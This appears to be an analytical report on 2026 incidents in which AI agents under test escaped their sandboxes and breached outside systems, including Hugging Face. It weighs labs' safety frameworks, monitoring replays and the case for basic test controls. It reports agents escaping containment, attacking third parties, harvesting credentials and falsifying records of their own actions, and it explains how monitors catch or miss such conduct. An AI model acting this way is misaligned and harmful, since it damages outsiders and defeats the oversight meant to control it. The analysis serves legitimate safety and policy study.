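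Some of that evidence was striking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on web browsers, a Mythos model once produced an exploit more reliable than the best previous human attempts. In AISI's simulated corporate networks, both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over the whole network, a task AISI estimated would take human experts several working days. When GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of Irregular's benchmarks, Irregular found that it had discovered several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. On Epoch AI's index of combined cyber results, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend.

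The discovery of unknown flaws matters most here because OpenAI's isolation of the models depended on the security of a piece of software they could reach. Once a model has found unknown flaws in widely used software, its developer should expect it to find one in the software that contains it.

Epoch AI's argument is about ability, though, and a model that can attack an outside company won't necessarily do so. Foreseeing the breach also required a reason to think an agent would leave its assigned target. Simon Willison was surprised enough to title his account *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026).

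There was some evidence of this too. Epoch AI points to a case AISI had recently described, in which testers accidentally gave a model an impossible cyber challenge. The model tried to get into the infrastructure running the test and set off a security alert. This was a smaller version of what happened in July, including the impossible task. ExploitGym's creators had also suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI describes investigating that claim as part of its inquiry into the breach.

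This evidence applies much less to the earliest cases. Epoch AI relies mostly on results for the Mythos models and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the first of Anthropic's four breaches happened in January with an early version of Opus 4.6. Few people would have predicted from that model's test scores that it would break into a real organisation. The January breach is therefore the most excusable of the four if judged only by foreseeability, but it is still inexcusable by the standards of ordinary practice, under which the machines should have been offline however weak the model was.

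### Warnings inside OpenAI

Some people at OpenAI had described the risk before July. On 1 July Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of its technical staff, gave a public talk about designing sandboxes for agents. According to The Stack, he warned that models might try to take control of a system simply because they were "overzealous" in trying to help. He recommended giving each sandbox its own small virtual machine, so that an agent that took over its sandbox would not automatically control the computer underneath. He also said that security had to come before performance.

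On 20 July, more than a week after the breach, OpenAI made such virtual machines compulsory throughout the research environment where it began. They might not have prevented the breach, since The Stack concluded from OpenAI's disclosures that the sandbox design was not the weak point. But the talk is strong evidence that someone at the company had imagined an agent attacking its own surroundings.

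OpenAI reportedly received more direct warnings too. According to The Stack, the Financial Times reported that someone had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, after models in earlier tests had shown they could escape their environments and attempt real damage. Costa (2026) reported in *OpenAI ignorou funcionários que avisaram sobre riscos de segurança* that the company had ignored employees who raised security risks, and that executives had written in emails that model tests needed to move as fast as possible. If that is accurate, OpenAI's problem was less a failure to foresee the danger than a decision about how much delay the danger justified. However, a few lines from an email exchange can mislead, and large companies receive many warnings that come to nothing.

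The best evidence comes from OpenAI's own timeline. On 8 May, an agent in training received an unintentionally impossible task. It tried to compromise an internal server to get internet access, but failed.

OpenAI seems to have reconstructed this episode afterwards from its logs, so it would be unfair to blame people for ignoring it. But employees noticed the warnings of late May and 27 June at the time. By 27 June, they had seen agents get onto the internet without permission and agents in a hacking test move between internal systems. They could have foreseen that an agent that did both might attack an outsider, even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face, and they still had two weeks to stop the tests.

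Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, made a related criticism in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He said that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, even though a long-running task can create new risks as it proceeds. He argued that each time an agent gains a new capability, testers should reconsider which tools it may use and whether the task should continue. The decision to resume cyber tests on 7 July, two days after responders found the compromised server, was an obvious time for such a review.

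OpenAI now largely concedes that it should have responded sooner. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, which is compatible with a reasonable decision that turned out badly. In the accompanying blog post, it wrote "should", which admits a mistake. Exame (2026) also reported that the company had acknowledged reacting too slowly to the containment failures. The admission covers OpenAI's response to the signals it had, but not Boone's complaint that the environment was badly designed from the start.

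### Would better monitoring have stopped the July attack?

OpenAI later tried to find out by replaying July's recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, probes first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

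OpenAI ran this test itself, after the event, on an attack that had partly prompted it to expand the system. The reported results also don't include a false alarm rate. A monitor that flags everything would pass the same test, so without that rate it's impossible to tell whether staff would have taken the alert seriously.

The times are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline. Agents first reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, about 76 hours later. An alert half an hour after they first reached the internet would have given OpenAI three days' warning. The 30-hour figure fits better with another escape, late on 9 July. If OpenAI counted from that one, its replay either left out the earlier access or didn't flag it.

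No outsider has confirmed the result. The independent review of the July events, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out before the replay figures and did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. The reviewers found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The agents also showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which helps a monitor that reads it, but agents that knew about such a monitor might behave differently.

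An incident in September was a better test because nobody had designed it. A model in training reached the live internet without permission. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. According to Exame, staff had expected an automatic shutdown, and its absence caused confusion.

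Even that slow response would have been fast enough in July if the alert had come 30 hours ahead. But OpenAI's responders might not have acted on it, since they had let a run continue after the genuine alert of 27 June. Better detection would therefore not have helped without a different rule about when to stop a run.

The replay is an awkward defence for OpenAI. The better the system performs on the July records, the more it suggests that a workable control would have prevented the breach, which supports the critics. OpenAI can fairly reply that it hadn't finished building this system by July. But it was already monitoring its coding agents' reasoning, so extending a version of that monitoring to its most dangerous tests depended more on priorities than on new technology.

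### Which replies hold up

OpenAI's main technical defence is that the agents exploited software flaws nobody had known about. Judged by ordinary practice, this excuses the flaws themselves, since no security team can repair a flaw it hasn't heard of. It doesn't excuse relying so heavily on one piece of software, because security teams use several layers of protection in case one has an unknown flaw. The defence is weaker still when judged by foreseeability. OpenAI had found agents exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the same server and reported it to the software's maker on 6 July. Two days later, the agents used a different one. The first flaw could have surprised anyone, but it gave the company good reason to expect another.

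The defence also covers only some of the events. On 19 July, in an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure separate from the one on Hugging Face, agents took control of a machine beneath their test environment through a flaw that had recently become public. The defence also does not apply to Anthropic, Meta or AISI, whose tests already had a route to the internet.

A more general reply is that the critics are judging in hindsight. Origo grants that it's easier for specialists to criticise afterwards, and this is a fair caution about what was foreseeable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them had joined the attack. None of the warnings described cooperation on that scale. The responders on 27 June may also have seen many alerts that looked just as serious and led nowhere. They deserve some benefit of the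 doubt, but the company as a whole deserves less, because its staff had separately made two observations that would have been alarming together.

The reply that critics are relying on hindsight is much weaker against the charge of poor practice. Labs can check that test machines are offline and use a separate login for each run without predicting what a model will do. Engineers take such precautions because they can't predict every failure.

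The labs can also point out that they disclosed their failures voluntarily. OpenAI announced its role in the breach a day after discovering it, and later published a detailed report. It gave the outside reviewers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. But the reviewers had only six days on site and could not cover the earlier incidents in training, and Fortune asked why OpenAI hadn't given them access to the model mainly responsible. Hugging Face had also made the breach public before OpenAI knew it was involved.

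The labs deserve credit for disclosing the breaches, partly because the critics rely on those disclosures for much of their evidence. But the disclosures came after the breaches, so they can't show that the safeguards were on time by either standard.

The remaining argument is that little harm was done. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and AISI found no resulting harm from its own incident. If the standard is ordinary practice, the amount of harm is irrelevant, because the test is whether the control was in place. If the standard is foreseeability, the amount does matter, because it would be unreasonable to demand expensive precautions against trivial damage. But the harm to consider is what a developer could have expected beforehand, including outcomes that didn't happen.

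Some of the restraint was luck. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly looking for information about how the test's scorer worked, and their target was a technology company that detected them within about two days. Fortune raised the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or a hospital. OpenAI was less alert. Agents had been interfering with its internal systems since at least June, and by the time it shut the tests down they had been able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios, including credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them.

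## Capability thresholds as the trigger for controls

By a third standard, a control is late if the developer's own safety framework already required it when the harm occurred. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the main document for applying this standard to the July breach. Outside experts said within days that the models had crossed its upper threshold.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, was in force in July. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it had apparently not published a third version by late November, so the second version covers the whole period.

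### How OpenAI defines High and Critical

The framework sets thresholds in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to OpenAI's summary, a High capability in any of these fields could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of hacking. It can do so by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent defences) or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

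A model reaches the Critical threshold if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand which results would indicate that a model may have crossed either threshold, but no score automatically counts as crossing one. It can follow these tests with slower work by human experts. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. OpenAI therefore decides whether its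 own model has crossed a threshold that would require it to add controls.

### What each threshold requires, and when

The duties for a model with dangerous cyber abilities depend on what the company is doing with it.

| Activity | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Large-scale use by staff | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model | Covered by the rule for development |
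| Development | Security controls | Safeguards even if OpenAI never plans a release; a halt until it has specified the standard for them |
| Dangerous-capability tests | No separate rule | No separate rule |

The last row matters most here. The framework has detailed instructions for making a test demanding. Testers are to use the best available tools and a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". But it has no matching instruction for containing that version while it runs, so the test controls have to come from the more general duties in the other rows.

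At the High threshold, the relevant general duty is to have security controls, including several layers of defence, isolation of workloads, access limited to what each job needs, round-the-clock monitoring by on-call staff, and outside audits. Much of this protects model weights, and the passages on access are mostly about employees and their devices. The same measures could also restrain an agent if a company applied them to one. Only one access rule explicitly covers "all models", including those below High. It requires that access to them be strictly limited, but it doesn't restrict what the models themselves can access.

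OpenAI lists the measures that best fit a hacking test under misaligned behaviour. They are limits on internet access, on credentials and on what a sandboxed model can reach, along with a second AI that supervises the agent's actions. However, OpenAI calls these measures illustrative and requires safeguards of this type only for large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company can satisfy a rule like this with a weak sandbox.

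The rule for Critical requires OpenAI to "halt further development" only until it has *specified* what safeguards would be good enough. A separate passage requires the safeguards themselves to be sufficient during development. OpenAI left the Critical standard undefined in the April 2025 text and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

### From High to Critical in 208 days

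In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. It later released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as the first to reach High in cybersecurity. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law With Its Own* (2026) gives the release date as 5 February 2026.

The intrusion into Hugging Face began 156 days later, on 11 July, and ended on 13 July. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. The move from High to Critical had taken 208 days, less than half the age of the document that was supposed to govern it.

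The evidence for the rating came from benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on web browsers. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws that became public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led assessments, it produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

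OpenAI continued some of its work on Astra between its August and September announcements. On 7 August it paused the activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, that smaller runs were continuing and that its largest planned run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it rated Astra Critical.

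Whether this amounts to the promised halt depends on how one reads "specified". OpenAI set stricter requirements on 7 August and held back work that failed them, which is close to the purpose of the rule. But it had said it would add the Critical standard to the framework before it had a Critical model, and it did not. *Path to Astra*, which announced Astra's rating, linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. Outsiders could read about OpenAI's handling of Astra in a series of blog posts but could not compare it with a standard fixed beforehand.

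A Critical rating does not prevent release either. OpenAI prepared Astra for public release with its most advanced hacking abilities held back. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said the model had helped build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

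### What the framework required of the July models

Astra's rating can't show whether OpenAI broke its own policy in July, because Astra did not take part in the intrusion. The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research prototype, which was responsible for most of the activity.

OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the High security controls applied during development, and safeguards against misuse applied to the version that customers used. OpenAI says retrospective testing suggests that these production safeguards would have prevented the breach. If so, the framework had already led the company to build adequate protection into the product, but the test ran without it, partly because, under the framework, testers are supposed to remove refusals.

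The prototype is harder to classify. OpenAI never meant to release it, and only a few employees used it. The framework mainly covers "deployments", which include agents used only inside the company if they represent a substantial advance in ability. OpenAI can also apply the framework to an unfinished model if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. OpenAI's incident report describes the prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It would be odd to hold such a model to a lower standard than Sol just because OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

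If the High security controls did apply to both models, OpenAI's compliance was mixed. The company had isolated the test environment and had staff on call to answer alerts. But the shared login is hard to reconcile with limiting access to what each job needs, and the barriers depended too much on a single piece of software. OpenAI could reply that the framework requires "layered" defences without setting a level of assurance or saying how many layers are needed and how independent they should be. Under the framework's wording, even the shared login is only a probable breach.

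### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

The more serious allegation that OpenAI broke the policy came before the July intrusion. In February, critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that a High rating requires. Six days after the release, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that this might also break a new Californian law.

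OpenAI disputed this reading. It said the extra protections were required only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

The words "in conjunction with" are in the framework's description of the risk, which is that a model with both abilities could get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise OpenAI's means of managing every other danger. The column that lists the duties requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a High model, without the condition that the model have both abilities.

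OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the framework is meant to match safeguards to risks, and one accepted way to meet the standard is to show that a model lacks the ability to act autonomously. But showing this requires evidence from tests, and a model may have an ability it has not demonstrated. Critics read the framework as requiring OpenAI to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, while OpenAI reads it as imposing no duty unless someone established that the model was.

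This defence stopped working in July. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did almost exactly that over several days. The founder of the Midas Project made this point in the Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) and asked where the safeguards were now.

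OpenAI could still argue that use of the prototype was not "large-scale", a term the framework does not define. Few employees used it, but roughly 1,200 agents were exchanging messages. The number of agents is the more sensible measure for a safeguard against what the model itself might do, since more agents create more risk however few people start them. Even so, most readers would not call a test a "deployment". OpenAI's monitoring also reflected the assumption that tests are not deployments. The company wrote in August that it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs because it considered those the riskiest.

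On this evidence, OpenAI failed to provide safeguards that its framework describes well and requires in a similar situation. It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the letter of the policy. Either answer is bad for the policy, because a hacking test by autonomous agents should not fall between two definitions.

### Had the July models already reached Critical?

If either model had been Critical, the framework would have required much more, including the halt. Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, three people suggested to Fortune that the Critical threshold might have been met. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the internally used model had met the definition. The Midas Project's founder said a plain reading of the text would lead to the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, was more cautious, saying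 that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said a review was under way with outside advisers. In its first disclosure, OpenAI had promised to take the results to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. Its later statements imply that it did not rate the prototype Critical. On 7 August OpenAI said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and on 1 September it called Astra the first Critical model. OpenAI did not discuss the prototype's rating separately in either announcement or explain how the definition of Critical applied to the July attack.

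The case against OpenAI is weak under the first definition, which requires exploits for flaws of every severity in *many* hardened critical systems. The July agents found several unknown flaws, but mostly in one internal server and one company's systems. The Midas Project's founder conceded that "all severity levels" might require deeper attacks than those public at the time.

The second definition fits much better. The agents were given the goal of solving their test and chose the target and the route without help. Their strategy could count as "novel" even though some security researchers thought the techniques were old, because the framework's examples of novel operations include attacks that use previously unknown flaws.

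The remaining question is whether the test environment was "hardened". OpenAI had described it as highly isolated, and the framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the targets that a Critical model might threaten. If the environment was hardened, the models did much of what the definition describes, and if it was not, the specialists who called the isolation inadequate were right. OpenAI can avoid both conclusions only by arguing that the environment was well protected by normal standards but not hardened in the definition's sense, and it has not explained where that line lies.

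There are two good reasons to doubt that the prototype met the Critical threshold. First, the definition concerns what "a model" can do, but some 700 agents took part in the attack and shared their discoveries, so perhaps no single agent could have done all of it. Second, the evidence for Astra is stronger in one respect, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software. Still, OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole and rated Astra Critical without first publishing proof that it could defeat *many* such systems. A similarly generous reading would have put the prototype at least close to that threshold.

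So the critics did not prove that the July models were Critical, but OpenAI could hardly have ruled this out by 20 July, when it connected its models to the breach. An event on 19 July supports the same conclusion. A different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure using material that earlier agents had left behind. This happened 19 days before OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

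A rating on 20 July would have changed little, since OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype five days later. To prevent the breach, the rating had to come before 11 July. The obvious time was 5 July, when responders found the compromised server. Under the framework, work on safeguards should start when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision. A reassessment on 5 July would have been reasonable, but the framework commits OpenAI only to start that work, not to pause testing until it is finished.

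### Thresholds at other companies

OpenAI's framework borrowed from competitors' policies. It cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its reports on capabilities and safeguards, and credits Meta's for some of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* groups protections into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 the company activated level 3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The level 3 measures made the weights harder to steal and limited misuse by customers, but did not restrict an agent in a hacking test. The 2025 policy had no formal threshold for cyber operations and treated them only as a capability that needed further investigation. When an early version of Claude Opus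 4.6 broke into an outside system in January 2026, the policy did not require better isolation at any level of hacking ability.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The breaches in its tests continued under the new version from April onwards. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, Anthropic has since ended live web access for its internal evaluations, but it did so after the breaches and not because a model had crossed a threshold.

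Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to triggering early action. Below each of its Critical Capability Levels, it sets an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber in 2025, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on mitigations. More frequent tests make it easier to catch a jump in ability, but without stricter containment they also create more chances for something to go wrong.

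Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, restricts access to a model rated High to a core research team and calls for development to stop at Critical. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, relies on measures such as how often a model answers dangerous requests, and on refusals and filters to keep that rate low. Both focus on who can use a model and what it will do for them. None of these 2025 policies appears to clearly require testers to isolate a hacking agent before it reaches a threshold. General security measures applied before that point, but these were mostly meant to protect the companies' models from theft.

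### Safety margins and "cannot rule out" rules

Developers can reduce the risk of relying on thresholds by adding a safety margin. They set a warning level below the real threshold, so that a test detects a model's rising capability before it reaches the threshold. The margin has to be larger than the progress a model could make between two tests plus the amount by which a test might underestimate the model's capability.

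Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests each time the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. The company would set its warning level so that a model reaching it should still be a sixfold increase away from the dangerous ability. A model that just missed the warning at one test should then still lack that ability at the next.

Success on AISI's expert-level hacking challenges rose from zero to 73% in about a year, or roughly six percentage points a month. With tests every three months, the threshold for controls would have to sit at least 18 points below the dangerous level, or 28 if poor testing tools also caused the tests to miss 10 points of ability. These figures assume steady progress, and a score on one benchmark is only a rough measure of skill. A sudden jump would exceed a margin of this size, and a margin wide enough for any jump would mean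 treating almost every new model as dangerous.

A margin also protects only against the harm that the threshold covers. OpenAI designed its thresholds around catastrophes. The basic techniques that Anthropic's models used would not have triggered a warning level set just below catastrophe.

A threshold normally applies once there is evidence that a model has the dangerous ability. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, it applies once there is no longer good evidence that the model lacks that ability. Anthropic used this rule for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI used it for Astra. OpenAI's stricter controls started 25 days earlier as a result. Without the rule, the company would have spent those days training and testing a Critical model under controls meant for a High one.

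The rule requires controls once a lab suspects a capability, without waiting for proof, but it doesn't cover the tests that first raise the suspicion. The doubts about Astra came from tests over the preceding few days, which had to run under whatever controls were already in place. OpenAI had tightened many of those controls after the breach in July. Without that breach, the first tests of a model able to defeat hardened systems might have taken place in the old environment.

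OpenAI's approach of December 2025 goes a step further, since planning as though every new model may be High requires no test result. Such a presumption would be much harder to sustain for Critical than for levels that require milder measures, because Critical requires a halt to development and no company will halt development on a presumption. The prospect of a halt also gives a developer a motive to find that a model is below the threshold, especially when the definition contains words as flexible as "many" and "hardened".

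The framework also applies a margin to containment. One of its examples is the "canary evaluation", in which testers give a model a simpler, weaker version of the real security controls. If the model can't defeat the weaker version, they have some reason to trust the real one, and if it can, they know to strengthen the real controls before relying on them. This is more useful for protecting outsiders than a general rating, because it compares the model with the sandbox that has to contain it. In May and June, agents at OpenAI got past the restrictions on the real server, which was an unplanned and more serious version of a failed canary test.

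## The argument for basic controls before any threshold is reached

A capability threshold can't protect outsiders during the tests that first reveal the capability. The obvious alternative is to have some controls in place from the start, whatever the model turns out to be able to do. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's dangerous ability first appears in training and testing.
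2. Measurement of that ability comes late and can err.
3. When a test fails, the harm falls on outsiders who did not consent to the risk.
4. Basic controls are cheap compared with that harm, and slow to add afterwards.
5. Developers should therefore have basic controls in place before they know whether a model has the ability.

The argument depends largely on the controls being basic, meaning that a competent security team could set them up for any test in which an agent runs commands. The team would check that the test machines have no unintended route to the internet, give each run its own short-lived credentials and write down which targets the agent may attack. It would also send alerts to someone on duty and rehearse stopping a run. A physical air gap or several independent layers of isolation would cost much more, and a developer could reasonably save those for models it already has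 cause to worry about.

### Where the argument comes from

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, contains most of this reasoning. METR compared AI with consumer products. Carmakers crash-test cars and drug companies run clinical trials before selling their products, because customers are most at risk. A powerful model can endanger the public before it has any customers. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals, possibly while still in training. If the company keeps the model secret until release, the public bears these risks without knowing about them.

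METR still wanted tests before release but thought other measures needed more attention. It asked developers to forecast the abilities of future models, to avoid building models that their protections could not handle, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also called for closer monitoring inside companies and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

The essay supports test controls only indirectly. METR named two abilities that call for strict security during development, automating AI research and building advanced bioweapons, and did not mention hacking tests. It also treated testing as a remedy, not as a possible source of harm. But its advice to test models earlier makes test controls more important, because a developer knows less about a model at that stage.

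In April 2025 Apollo Research, another outside testing organisation, published a report on AI that companies use internally. Apollo's main worries were that a system with the wrong goals could escape control while helping with a company's own AI research, and that a few people could gain great power without outsiders noticing. A hacking test is much less serious than either, but it also involves a company running a powerful model that the public can't see, which worried both organisations.

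### Objections to the premises

The argument for basic controls applies to the parts of training and testing in which a model can run commands. A model that has learned to write exploits can't use them until someone gives it tools and a connection, so the ability does no harm while the model is training only on text. The danger can still begin in training, because developers also train models as agents, with tools. The agent that tried to compromise an internal OpenAI server on 8 May was in training.

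In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the July attack "kind of an upper bound" because OpenAI had disabled guardrails that might have prevented it in ordinary use. That matters for judging the product, but it doesn't make the test less dangerous, since the version that reached Hugging Face had those guardrails disabled.

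The claim that measurement comes late is hard to square with the critics' argument that the labs could have foreseen the breach. Epoch AI argued that public tests had shown by July what these models could do. If those tests made the breach foreseeable, they could apparently have triggered controls in time. But the results Epoch AI cited came from models that testers had already run with weakened safeguards, so a developer could use them to prepare for later tests of a model but not for the first one.

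Tests also tend to underestimate a model's capabilities. In a February 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, excerpted by Longterm Wiki, METR wrote that neither its own tests nor the results OpenAI had shared were enough to rule out all large-scale risks. Its tentative view of the model rested mainly on a general understanding of current systems. That kind of judgement is reasonable as long as each new model resembles the last, and it is least reliable when a model is suddenly much more capable than its predecessors.

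Consent is a weaker basis for the argument than it appears. Drivers impose risks on strangers every day without asking them, and society mostly responds by making careless drivers pay for the damage. Marcus favours something similar for AI. He complained that companies respond to problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought", and thought the industry might slow down only if the law held it unambiguously liable for the harm it caused. Liability would let each developer choose its own precautions, which is attractive when the developer knows its systems better than any regulator does.

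However, liability works only if the victim discovers the harm and can trace it. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had not noticed the attacks, and Anthropic took at least six months to find the January breach in its own records. A developer that expects to pay for only some of the damage will take too few precautions. Outsiders benefit from these tests and might accept the risk if asked, but they would hardly agree to a test on machines that nobody had checked.

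The most serious difficulty is cost. OpenAI already had a sandbox, and its models defeated it. OpenAI has since added a second layer of isolation and wider monitoring, neither of which is cheap. The controls that stop strong models may therefore be too expensive to count as basic.

This is partly true of the Hugging Face case, though less so than OpenAI's account of unknown software flaws might suggest. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, described what he saw as "a sandbox with a hole, and a system that appears to have been unmonitored" in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*. OpenAI had some alerts, but separate logins and a firm rule for stopping a run would have been cheap and might have limited the attack. Basic controls would have helped far more in Irregular's misconfigured tests.

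It's also debatable whether controls are slow to add. After the July breach, the Alliance told security chiefs to immediately limit unnecessary permissions and confirm that they could shut down risky activity, to start monitoring their agents' behaviour within the month, and to assign responsibility and rehearse incidents within the quarter. The advice was for companies that use agents, but it suggests that a lab could add the simplest controls in days. That is too slow once an attack is under way, since the agents at Hugging Face needed only hours. Better containment technology takes longer still. James Mickens told Harvard Gazette that his research group had published designs in 2025 for software and hardware that would make sandbox escapes harder, and that some people had dismissed the danger as science fiction.

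### How likely must the danger be?

A simple calculation shows how sure a developer needs to be before controls are worth their cost. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any real test. Controls pay when

p × h × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, h is the chance that an uncontrolled test of such a model harms an outsider, r is the share of that harm the controls prevent, L is the average loss when harm occurs, and c is the cost of the controls.

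Suppose h is 2%, r is 90%, L is $50 million and c is $60,000. If the model has the ability, the controls prevent an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $50 million, or $900,000, of harm per test. They are therefore worth their cost if p, the chance that the model is dangerous, is more than $60,000 / $900,000, or about 6.7%. If L is only $5 million, the average harm prevented falls to $90,000, and p has to exceed about 67%.

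The result also depends on which controls the developer considers. Checking the network connections might cost a tenth as much and prevent only half the harm.

| Controls | Break-even p if the loss is $50 million | Break-even p if the loss is $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000, preventing 90% of the harm | 6.7% | 67% |
| $6,000, preventing 50% of the harm | 1.2% | 12% |

A developer that waits for proof leaves its tests uncontrolled until p is close to 100%. If the loss is $50 million and p is 20%, each uncontrolled test saves the developer $60,000 but adds $180,000 of expected harm. Waiting for 95% certainty before buying the $60,000 controls is correct only if the loss is about $3.5 million. If the loss is greater, the controls are worth buying at a lower level of certainty, and if it is below about $3.3 million, they aren't worth buying even when the developer is sure. Proof is therefore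 the right standard only for a very narrow range of losses. In the example with a $5 million loss, the developer should wait for more evidence but buy the controls well before it has proof.

A negative test result may not settle the matter either. Suppose p is 20%, and the test misses the ability in 30% of the models that have it but gives no false positives. After a negative result, p is still 0.06 ÷ 0.86, or about 7%. With a loss of $50 million, that is just above the break-even point, so the developer should still keep the controls.

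The developer's incentives also differ from society's, because it pays c while outsiders suffer most of L. Suppose the true loss is $50 million but the developer expects to bear only a tenth of it, through compensation and damage to its reputation. It will then treat L as $5 million and wait until p reaches 67% before adding controls, although they are worth their cost to society once p reaches 6.7%. Full liability would close this gap if victims could trace every breach, but a compulsory control would not depend on tracing.

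All this assumes that a weak model can't hurt anyone, and the January breach casts doubt on that assumption. If an uncontrolled test of a weak model has at least a 1 in 750 chance of causing a $50 million loss, the $60,000 controls are worth the money whatever p is, and there is no reason to wait for information about the model's ability.

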